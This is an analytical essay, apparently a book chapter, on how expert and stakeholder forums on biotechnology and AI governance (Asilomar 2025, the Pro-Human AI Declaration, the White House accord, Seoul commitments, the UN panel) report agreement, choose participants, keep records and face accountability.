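Once the guests have agreed on a text, the convener has to tell outsiders how many of them support it and whom they represent. Few readers check either point, so a convener can easily present the opinion of a hand-picked group as the view of a profession or of the public. An important choice is the endorsement threshold, the share of participants who must support a statement before the meeting publishes it as its own. A biotechnology summit in 2025 published any text that a tenth of its guests would endorse. The organisers of an AI conference in 2026 reported that at least 94% of theirs had approved every principle. Even 94% approval is weak evidence of what anyone outside the room thinks.

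### Twenty-seven entreaties

From 23 to 26 February 2025, about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar, fifty years after the conference there on recombinant DNA. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, organised the summit with colleagues from Stanford and the Science History Institute, including Drew Endy, who had stayed away from the closed Harvard genome meeting in 2016. Campos said in his welcome that the summit was an effort to address criticisms of the 1975 conference (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). The guests therefore included social scientists, artists, journalists, regulators and dozens of early-career researchers. The programme covered biological weapons, which the organisers in 1975 had excluded.

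The organisers also gave up the idea of a single statement. Guests split into working groups on five themes and could move between them. No one person could follow everything, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025). Participants then spent three months drafting, revising and endorsing texts, which the organisers called entreaties. At least 10% of the attendees had to endorse an entreaty before Rice's library would publish it, and 27 passed, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). In practice, 30 people had to agree to be named as authors or endorsers, so a large drafting group needed few outside supporters.

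A low threshold made sense because a guest who had spent the week on synthetic cells was not qualified to judge a text on biological weapons. A vote of all 300 would mostly have measured how far people trusted their colleagues. The rule also discouraged grand claims, because each entreaty represents only the people named on it. *On Trust* (Kong, 2025) even describes the participants as "our own collective bubble".

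The rule allows contradictory texts to pass. In principle, ten separate groups of 30 could each have published a different answer to the same question. The rule also counts only supporters, so a reader can't tell whether the other 270 guests rejected an entreaty, were indifferent or never read it. The organisers could have learned this by letting guests register opposition as well as support.

### The protest

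On the second day of the summit, civil society groups published an open statement rejecting it. By then 49 organisations and 41 individuals had signed, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). The signatories described the summit as "a closed-door event of screened participants geared towards those who stand to gain". They wanted governments to regulate biotechnology through regulators with political authority, independent finances and clear responsibilities. The Canadian Biotechnology Action Network, which also signed, expected the organisers to use the conference to "give a green light to unfettered biotech research" (CBAN, 2025).

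That prediction was too gloomy, since the 27 entreaties include a condemnation of biological weapons and a proposal for evaluating the hazards of organisms that people release into the environment. The complaint about the guest list is stronger. Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, who got a grant to attend, writes in *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (2025) that most participants worked in biotechnology and that the guests from the Global South had no part in organising the working groups. A supporter of the technology who enjoyed the summit and wrote about it for ISAAA AfriCenter was also "among the few Africans" there.

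GMWatch also reports that several scientists critical of biotechnology applied but did not get in. The charge is serious but hard to assess without knowing how many supporters the organisers also turned away. Kosmehl's presence shows that they didn't exclude every critic.

Who attends matters especially under a 10% rule, because the rule protects a minority only if enough of its members are present. A guest who wanted to stop all releases of engineered organisms would have needed 29 others to agree. If the organisers had admitted only a dozen people who held that view, no such entreaty could have appeared, and a later reader might conclude that nobody wanted one.

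Kosmehl describes a milder version of this problem. One group worked on "environmental safety levels", which would rank the precautions for using engineered organisms outdoors, much as biosafety levels do for laboratories. By the last day, participants were suggesting a new name without the word "safety", partly to reflect the benefits of releasing the organisms as well.

### What signing an entreaty commits anyone to

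In August 2026 Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis in *Trends in Biotechnology* that sorts the 27 entreaties into six groups: regulation, governance, release, data, research and community. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, discusses their work in Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026). She finds that they work hard to reconcile positions that don't obviously agree, and she praises them for accepting disagreement where it remains. An official with no time to read all 27 entreaties will find the analysis useful, but shouldn't treat it as something the summit agreed on, because the participants endorsed the separate texts.

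Nerlich argues that an entreaty binds nobody. She draws on speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what people do by saying things. The philosopher John Searle distinguished commissives, such as promises, which commit the speaker to act, from directives, such as requests, which try to get someone else to act. On Nerlich's reading, the scientists of 1975 promised not to proceed without containment, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules. The organisers of 2025 defined an entreaty as "a humble but urgent request for engagement". People who sign a request don't commit themselves to anything, so regulators have no commitment to adopt. Spreading the requests over 27 texts makes it even harder to hold anyone responsible, although Nerlich thinks the many voices are probably more honest than a claim of consensus.

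Her point about regulators goes too far, because regulators often adopt requests. The Berg letter asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and it did. Some of the entreaties are also specific enough for an agency to act on. The one on AI proposes graded levels of access to biological data and a confidential log of orders for synthetic DNA and other biological molecules. A government could require both even if no one had promised to adopt them.

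She is more persuasive about accountability. Colleagues could have accused a biologist who voted for the 1975 statement and then ignored the containment rules of breaking a promise, but no one can accuse the signatories of an entreaty of breaking it. An example raised at the summit shows why this might matter. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of its release, a user had put them back and posted the result online. Asking people to engage with the problem would not have stopped that user.

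The organisers could have answered much of Nerlich's objection by asking each endorser to say what they would do themselves. For example, a laboratory head who signed the text on data access could have promised to apply the proposed levels to the laboratory's own models.

### The declaration from New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute, which had required 90% support for its principles in 2017, invited very different guests to its conference in New Orleans in January 2026. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, written for The Verge, Nguyen (2026) describes about 90 people gathering at a Marriott hotel, including church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and supporters of Donald Trump. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, and the institute kept the list of attendees private.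 Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the resulting text, the institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), carries the dates 26 to 28 January, and the organiser is more likely to be right.

Nobody from the AI industry was invited. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice". She had noticed that corporate interests eventually dominated the room at other events "just by nature of their size and weight and funding capabilities". Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, said that former colleagues now ran corporations racing to build artificial general intelligence. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the institute's principles in 2017.

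Javorsky thought the absence of big technology companies and public scrutiny helped the group agree so quickly. Easier agreement is probably also the best argument for the secrecy. A union official and a Trump supporter who are seen negotiating together may have to defend the talks to their own members before they have agreed on anything.

The declaration, which the institute published on 4 March, contains 33 principles under five headings. Some are modest, such as labels on content that people might mistake for human work. Others are far-reaching, including criminal penalties for executives in certain cases and a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe. According to Nguyen, 94% of the attendees approved even the least popular principle, which means that at most five or six of the roughly 90 guests declined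 to support any given principle. Joe Allen of the advocacy group Humans First, who attended, was surprised by how fast the attendees agreed.

Participants in several earlier workshops had written the declaration, and the coalition met in New Orleans "to ratify it", according to the institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped to draft it but could not attend. Marianna Richardson, whose interfaith organisation signed the declaration, recalls in *Keep the Future Human* (Richardson, 2026) that the goal was to have a declaration by the end of the conference. She writes that Aguirre opened the conference by describing the industry's course as a "race to replace" people, a phrase that also appears in the preamble.

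It is unclear how much of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) each signatory endorses. In the version dated January, only the institute signs the preamble, and according to a line below it, the signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The web version leaves out both the signature and the line, so a reader could reasonably assume that every signatory had approved every word, including the preamble's claim that "an influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity.

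### Whether the secrecy was fair

The groups that protested against Asilomar in 2025 objected that it was a closed-door event with screened participants. That description fits New Orleans at least as well, since Asilomar invited journalists and named the people who endorsed its texts. The institute's position is also awkward because one of its own principles is that decisions about AI's role in transforming society "require democratic support". Unlike with Bletchley, outsiders can't check whether insiders dominated the New Orleans meeting, because they don't have the participant list.

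Excluding companies removes one source of dominance but leaves the host's. The institute chose the guests, opened the discussion, wrote the preamble, commissioned a poll and launched an advertising campaign that will cost up to $8 million. It has no products to protect, but in New Orleans it had more influence and money to promote its position than most of its guests had to promote theirs. Excluding companies may also have left useful questions unasked. One principle forbids systems that can "autonomously self-improve", and Aguirre told the guests that current models could already write and improve their own code. An engineer from an AI company could have said whether the principle would ban those models.

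The institute can fairly reply that it was building a coalition. Unions, churches and parties all plan campaigns in private, and this campaign's supporters had to persuade legislators in public afterwards. The signatories are also public, and by late 2026 the website listed 313 organisations and 908 individuals, including Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Readers can question any of them about the text, which they can't do with the anonymous participants in most closed forums.

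This reply is convincing as long as the institute speaks for a coalition, but less so when it claims to speak for the public. The high level of agreement among participants encourages the institute to make that claim.

### The arithmetic of selection

A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows how easily a convener can produce near-unanimity. Suppose that a share *p* of the public agrees with a statement, and that supporters end up in the room *r* times as readily as opponents do. For every opponent's chance of attending, a supporter has *r* chances, so the expected share of supporters among the guests is

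*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*).

If half the public agrees and *r* is 9, this gives 4.5 / (4.5 + 0.5), or 90%. If only 30% of the public agrees, the convener needs an *r* of 21 to reach 90%. Solving the formula for *r* gives the following values.

| Share of the public that agrees | *r* needed for 90% support in the room | *r* needed for 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 37 |
| 50% | 9 | 16 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 6.7 |
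| 80% | 2.3 | 3.9 |

An *r* of 9 can arise without any intention to deceive. Attendees must first be invited and then accept, and the biases at these two steps multiply. If the convener is three times as likely to know a given supporter as a given opponent, and supporters are three times as likely to give up three days to attend, *r* is already 9. A convener who invites people because they are worried about AI will push it much higher.

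The same arithmetic applies at Asilomar, where the threshold is only 10%. A view held by 1% of the public would have the support of 10% of the guests if *r* were 11. The 10% rule can make a fringe opinion look respectable, though readers who know about it will not mistake such an opinion for a consensus.

The formula assumes that the guests' opinions do not change during the meeting and that they vote as they really think. At an actual meeting, people persuade each other, and drafters soften a sentence until nearly everyone can accept it. Some people may also vote for it reluctantly because they don't want to spoil the occasion, roughly as Ephraim Anderson did at Asilomar in 1975.

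### The poll of likely voters

Javorsky accepted that civil society groups meeting together can wrongly think they are representative. "But you have to actually validate those with real people," she told Nguyen. The institute therefore commissioned an online poll of 1,004 likely American voters, which Tavern Research conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026, between the conference and the declaration's release. Few conveners test their conclusions like this, and the institute published the poll's full wording and results.

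For each of six pairs of opposing statements, respondents chose the one they agreed with more or "Not sure". In the pair that summed up the dispute, 80% preferred strong human control and regulation, 10% preferred fast and lightly regulated development, and 10% weren't sure. The narrowest margin was 69% to 16%, on preventing monopolies and the concentration of control. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) calls the findings "a clear mandate for policymakers".

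The full wording of the paired statements in Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) is a reason to read the results with caution. Statement A in the summary pair combines human control, limits on concentrated power, protection for children, privacy rights and corporate liability. Respondents who liked most of this package but opposed wider liability had to choose either it or a statement favoring low barriers, narrow liability and letting markets decide what works. Another pair contrasts the view that AI should not replace family and friends with the view that it should be allowed to act as a tutor, coach or companion for people who want one. Many parents could agree with both. Respondents couldn't choose a middle position in any pair, or say that companies should stop building powerful AI altogether.

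The poll then asked whether respondents agreed with individual principles from the declaration. They rated one side's proposals without seeing alternatives, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. On prohibiting superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus and strong public support, 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 24% weren't sure and 9% disagreed. The institute's headline figure of 69% is correct, but it doesn't show how many people were undecided.

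The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 435 people. The difference from the actual sample size probably comes from the weighting, since the pollsters adjusted for several characteristics and for whether people had passed attention checks. The margin hardly matters when the result is 80% to 10%, and the choice of answer options matters much more.

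A second poll partly supports the Future of Life Institute. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between several policies for advanced AI. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative and that having no regulation always lost, so the preference for rules doesn't depend on the Future of Life Institute's wording. But the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) finds that most voters favour measures for deploying AI safely over an outright ban. A legislator who had seen only the February poll might overestimate support for a ban.

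The two figures for the principle on superintelligence also give a rough estimate of *r* in New Orleans. At least 94% of the guests approved it, against 69% of the voters. This makes *r* about 7 if respondents who weren't sure count as non-supporters, and about 2 if they are left out. Both estimates are only suggestive, because discussion during the conference could also have raised support and the poll's wording may have inflated the 69%. Still, the selection needed to explain the gap was fairly mild, and the guests were more enthusiastic about a view that many voters already held.

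### What high agreement is evidence of

A vote of 94% shows that the people who voted could accept the wording. What else a reader can infer depends on how the guests differed from one another. The New Orleans guests disagreed about most of American politics, so their agreement is good evidence that worry about AI companies crosses party lines. The poll supports this, since 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose the same side of the summary pair. But the guests disagreed much less about the companies themselves. According to Nguyen, all of them were fed up with the way large technology companies had dismissed their concerns.

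High agreement on each principle doesn't prove that anyone supports the whole list. If five of the 90 guests had rejected each of the 33 principles, there would have been 165 rejections, enough for every guest to have rejected at least one. In practice, a few people probably cast most of the dissenting votes. The published figure gives only the lowest result for any principle, so it doesn't show how many guests approved all 33. The institute could publish that share.

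Guests who agreed on a principle may also have understood it differently. The declaration states that AI's economic benefits "should be shared broadly". A socialist might read this as a demand for redistribution and a conservative as a demand for more competition, and both could vote for it. The disagreement will return when someone drafts a law. When it signed, the Project Liberty Institute noted that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration".

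### Writing an honest statement

A convener should begin by reporting how many people they invited, how they chose them, how many came and how many voted on each item. Even under the Chatham House Rule, the convener could say, for example, that 20 guests came from unions, 15 from churches and none from AI companies.

Signatures added later belong in a separate list, because those people could only accept or refuse a finished text. The campaign group Ekō has since collected public signatures for the declaration, which are evidence of support for it but not of participation in drafting it. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says these signatures will give lawmakers "a political mandate". Long lists also need checking. The institute first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, had signed, but the signatory was the separate AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The institute's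 list of organisations also repeats several names and includes one entry that reads "Self".

The threshold is informative only if the convener set it before the vote. Otherwise the convener can choose which proposals to keep after counting and call the lowest score among them the threshold. The convener should also publish the proposals that fell short, with their scores. The institute's account of its 2017 conference left these out. When a meeting publishes only principles with over 90% support, the rule guarantees near-unanimity on those principles, whatever the guests thought about everything else.

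Dissenters should be able to explain themselves next to the text they rejected, as Andrew Lewis did at Asilomar in 1975 with his one-person minority report. More recently, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute explained its qualified support for the New Orleans principles in a statement, from which readers learn more than they would from another name on the list of supporters. It backed the "spirit" of the principles but added that people should not concede that the adoption of AI is inevitable, and that workers must help decide when and how companies use it.

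The statement should also make clear who wrote it and on whose behalf. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) does this in its first sentence. The document came out of a conference of more than 100 experts in April 2026, but opens with "We, the Secretariat, adopt the following principles" and describes the experts' deliberations as the basis for them. The organisers thus take responsibility for the wording instead of attributing it to experts who may have disagreed with parts of it. They would have done better still to say how many of the experts agreed.

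Conveners are most reluctant to say whom their statement does not represent. They tend to list the kinds of people who came, which leaves readers to work out who was missing. A note under the New Orleans declaration could have read as follows:

The Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to vote on principles that earlier workshops had drafted. It invited nobody from the AI industry and did not choose its guests to represent the public. At least 94% of the guests approved each principle. In a later poll, 69% of likely voters agreed with the principle on superintelligence, and 24% were not sure.

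## Keeping records and answering for the results

A note of who approved a text doesn't show who wrote the first draft, which proposals were dropped or whether anyone kept the promises in it. To find out, outsiders need a record of the meeting and a way to question the people who were there. A White House lunch in September 2026 left such a thin record that reporters had to rely on unnamed sources to work out who had written its main document.

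### The White House lunch

On 29 September, Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had lunch with the leaders of the largest American technology companies. The lunch produced a one-page text called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told officials to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI.

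*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four layers of checks that the companies promised. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. No law enforces these promises, and Trump called the accord "morally binding".

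The people who signed the accord gave differing accounts of it. Trump said, "They're going to police themselves," as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). Musk told the same reporters that the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework", which would be a different arrangement. The accord's text provides for a third, an outside auditor. Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

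The White House presented the accord as an agreement between the president and the industry. A day later, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson at the dinner, that he sent a draft to other executives before the lunch, and that Huang helped to gather support. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had also helped to shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The sources were all anonymous and may have wanted to give or deny someone credit, but two newsrooms separately reached the same conclusion. The accord therefore probably began as a draft by the head of a company it covers.

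Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell what the officials changed. They also don't know why Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. The two companies may have thought the text too strict, too weak or irrelevant to them, and a legislator would learn something different about it from each reason. It is also unclear whether the companies that signed got anything in return. Earlier that day Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, while the accord leaves open turning its steps into law "over time". He also told reporters that the executives had agreed to spend more on communities near their data centres, but that promise isn't among the four commitments, and outsiders don't know who made it or how much they offered.

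Even the attendance is uncertain. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) lists 31 people who had accepted, but the seating chart that Trump posted had 34 places, according to The Straits Times' *How seating at Trump's AI luncheon reveals who has the President's ear*. Apart from Trump and Johnson, the 31 are 19 executives and investors and 10 officials, with no independent researcher, trade unionist or consumer advocate. On the guest list alone, the charge of insider dominance is therefore much stronger here than it was at Bletchley.

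The lunch was more open than the G7's at Évian in one respect. Trump took reporters' questions for about half an hour afterwards, with the executives standing behind him (The Standard, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*, 2026). But the reporters didn't yet know who had drafted the accord, so they couldn't ask Zuckerberg why he had left out penalties and deadlines.

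### What a forum can publish

A convener could have answered most of these questions in a few pages. The table lists what a forum can publish and what it can fairly withhold.

| Item | What an outsider can check | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and their employers | Which groups are missing, and who was there for the decision | The name of a guest whom publicity would endanger |
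| Funders and amounts | Whether sponsors received seats or speaking slots | Small gifts from individuals |
| Participants' interests, such as shares, consulting and political donations | Whether the supporters of a proposal stand to gain from it | The exact value of a holding, if a range will do |
| Agenda, before the meeting | What the convener left out | The details of a dangerous finding, though not the fact that the guests will discuss one |
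| Drafts, with the name of whoever wrote the first | What changed, and after whose comments | Versions still under negotiation, until the text is final |
| Summary of the arguments | Whether anyone raised the obvious objections | Who said what |
| Dissents | How solid the agreement was | The identity of a dissenter who could lose a job |

Conveners rarely disclose their guests' interests voluntarily, and outsiders usually learn about them only when a law requires disclosure. The Standard reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Reporters could learn this because American law requires such committees to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. No similar register covers a professor's consulting for an AI company or gifts to private foundations that hold conferences.

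Drafts are probably the most useful records to publish for the least work, since the convener already has them. The accord's history shows that participants already do the real drafting earlier, by telephone, which critics say publishing drafts would cause. Requiring the convener to name the author of the first draft would reveal at least part of that earlier work.

The record also needs an author without a stake in the result, because an organiser who writes the summary can make a quarrel sound like a useful exchange of views. The organiser can instead ask an outsider, such as a historian or a retired judge, to take notes, let the guests correct errors of fact, and deposit the full notes in an archive that opens on a fixed date.

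A dispute about a government document gives a sensible way to decide what should be public. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system under which federal officials examine the most advanced models before release, and the government kept the rules confidential. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked the government to publish them. They accepted that it might withhold some portions for national security or confidentiality, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller laboratories and leave Congress legislating without knowing what the executive branch already did.

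The same division suits most forums. Dangerous technical details can stay secret, but the rule for deciding which models need a test should be public, because the people it affects can object to it only if they know what it is.

### How Asilomar's conclusions reached the public

After a closed meeting, a public body can also open the conclusions to the public by treating them as a proposal. It publishes the text and the reasons for it, invites comments, answers them in writing and remains free to reject any part. The NIH did most of this with the Asilomar recommendations, but it took nearly four years.

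The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the Asilomar conference ended. All its members were then scientists. It spent the rest of the year drafting guidelines. On 9 and 10 February 1976, the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, put the draft before a public meeting of a different committee, which included lawyers and ethicists, and heard from both critics and supporters of the research. He sent some of the critics' objections back to the RAC. When he issued the guidelines on 23 June, he also published a long explanation of how he had settled the disputed points. By then the RAC had two members who were not scientists, the political scientist Emmette Redford and the ethicist LeRoy Walters.

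Fredrickson's explanation was a large advance on Asilomar, where nobody had to say why the organisers ignored the letter from Science for the People. But the review began after the scientists had settled on containment as the basic approach. The NIH also published its draft assessment of the environmental effects only after issuing the guidelines, although such an assessment is meant to inform the decision.

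The bigger change came in December 1978. The NIH wanted to relax the rules, but Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the agency, insisted on giving the public a larger role first. After a hearing in September, his department enlarged the RAC from 11 members to 25 and gave about a third of the places to people who worked in law, ethics, the environment or public health. One was Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge residents' board. The NIH now had to announce major proposals in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, 30 days before the RAC discussed them. Each institution doing the research also had to fill at least a fifth of its safety committee with outsiders.

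The RAC went on relaxing the rules after its membership widened, because years of experiments had produced no sign of the feared accidents. But an episode in 1981 and 1982 suggests that the new members made some difference. Two scientists on the committee, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH published the proposal for comment, and in February 1982 the RAC voted to simplify the rules but keep them compulsory for institutions that received NIH money. Scientists helped write that compromise, so the lay members don't deserve all the credit. But the procedure made the committee defend in public a choice that researchers could have made quickly in a meeting of their own.

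Openness had limits here too. Companies without NIH grants followed the guidelines voluntarily, and the RAC closed parts of its meetings to discuss their trade secrets. The guidelines are still the best example of how a private agreement among experts can become a rule that outsiders may challenge. This worked because a public agency could enforce the rule by withholding money.

The White House accord has no such agency yet. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, and report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. The companies have promised to have their minimum standards in place by 31 January. Unless the officials consult early and pass on what they hear, the groups will be commenting on standards that already exist, much as the results of the Paris consultation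 went to working groups that had been meeting for months.

### Who checked the promises made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included the leading American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, stating the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level, but the commitments did not provide for anyone to check whether companies kept these promises.

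Outside groups did the checking instead. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, all of them among the 20 signatories. The other eight, including IBM, Samsung and Mistral, had none. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would finish within three months. The Midas Project, which monitors technology companies, noticed that xAI had missed the deadline, and xAI published the final version in August.

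Publishing a document is the easiest of the Seoul promises to verify, so 60% is probably a generous measure of compliance. The promise to stop is much harder to check, because only the company knows how close its models have come to its own limits. The disagreement over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the difficulty. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing the model before it published the details of its safety testing. Google maintained that it had kept its commitments, which did not appoint anyone to decide who was right.

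The public evidence is no better for an earlier set of promises, which 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues looked for that evidence in 2025, and the companies averaged 52% overall and 17% on protecting their models from theft. Companies may do more than they disclose, particularly about security, so these scores are only a lower limit on what they did.

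State legislators have since made part of this compulsory. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it has to publish the change and explain why it made it.

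New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the trade publication The Paypers reported in November. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California followed in October with laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which matters because an unvetted auditor might approve almost anything.

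The laws now require companies to publish the frameworks they promised at Seoul, and California's law penalizes those that don't. The laws do less to strengthen the promise to stop, because each company writes its own framework and chooses its own limit. They also may well not cover most of the eight signatories that never published a framework, because few of those companies train models large enough to qualify.

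The White House accord started with the same weakness as the Seoul text and has improved a little. On 3 December officials met the six companies again, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the dates they set. By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By the end of January it is to have minimum standards in place and will "aim to" hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments also don't require companies to publish their auditors' findings. By January an outsider will be able to count how many companies have hired an auditor, which is roughly what METR could do with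 the Seoul frameworks.

According to AP, the companies were already doing some of what the accord asks, or had promised to, so full compliance would prove little. A better test is whether a company does something it had previously refused to do, or reports a failure it could have hidden.

### Who can impose consequences

An outsider who finds that a forum has broken a promise still needs someone who can act on it. No single body supervises private forums, but several kinds of people have some power over them.

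A funder has the most direct power, because it can refuse to pay for a meeting that won't publish its agenda and guest list. Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH research grants after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. That made the guidelines matter to scientists who had never been to Asilomar. Funding pressure works badly when the convener pays for its own meeting or the funder wants the same result. A company that sponsors a conference on its own industry is unlikely to withdraw its money because the conference is too favorable to that industry.

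Participants can leave and say why. In 2020 Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI, which technology companies had founded, saying it had not found that the partnership changed the companies' behaviour. The partnership carried on, so the direct effect was small, but the public learned something from a member that the partnership would never have published. Microsoft and Amazon also withheld their support from the accord, but they gave no reasons, so the public learned much less. A convener who bans guests from explaining a departure removes one of the few checks that work from inside.

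Reporters can embarrass a convener quickly, and they identified the accord's author within a day. But they depend on people who choose to talk, perhaps for reasons of their own. A company can also usually wait until coverage fades.

Legislators, unlike reporters, can compel witnesses to answer. But the Speaker of the House was a host of the lunch, and the idea for the accord seems to have started in a conversation with him. Congress is now considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, includes many of the accord's principles, and the Speaker has a large say over which bills the House votes on. He may favour the bill, but he would be judging an arrangement that he helped to start.

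Courts can impose the heaviest penalties, but only if somebody has broken a law. After the NIH approved an outdoor test of genetically modified bacteria on potato plants, the activist Jeremy Rifkin's foundation sued, and in 1984 a federal judge, John Sirica, blocked the test. An appeals court upheld his decision in 1985 because the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects, as the law required. If the scientists at Asilomar had approved the test themselves, the foundation would have had no such legal duty to enforce.

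The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups that advise the American government to announce their meetings, normally hold them in public, keep minutes and balance the opinions among their members. The RAC worked under this law. But in 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney ran an energy task force that consulted companies in private, and two organisations sued for its records. In 2005 an appeals court ruled against them, finding that the Act does not cover a group in which only officials have a vote.

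One lunch is almost certainly too informal to count as an advisory committee. But the accord's signatories have also promised to "meet regularly to establish standards", and if officials come to rely on those standards, a plaintiff could argue that the companies have become one. Crowell & Moring thinks the promise may also raise antitrust concerns.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created its own AI forum, which has more formal rules and consists of two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises evidence about the technology's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss it. Neither body can make binding rules. The UN also narrowed the agenda by leaving out military uses, but it did so in a public resolution that governments had negotiated.

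The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Anyone qualified could respond to an open call. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff can't serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. The secretary-general proposes the list and the General Assembly appoints the members. By comparison, Berg chose his own committee in 1974, and Bletchley's published list included no reasons for the invitations.

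More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the secretary-general's 40 nominees by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The vote gave every government a public chance to object, which few technology forums offer. But although the call for applicants was open, officials chose the 40 out of public view, and governments voted only on the finished list. Publishing a sentence of reasons for each member would let outsiders judge those choices.

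The first dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, less than five months after the panel's appointment, which left its 40 members little time to agree on what the evidence showed. The panel will have longer to prepare for the next dialogue, due in New York in 2027.

The panel does much better on Bovens's three conditions than the White House lunch. Its members' names and the rules for choosing them are public, it has to report to the Assembly, and the Assembly can decline to reappoint a member who performs badly. But the panel is accountable only to governments, and only for a report that binds nobody. The White House lunch did include the heads of the companies, but nobody outside was entitled to question them. Many of the systems the panel studies belong to companies based in a country that voted against its membership, and the panel cannot make them hand over their test results.
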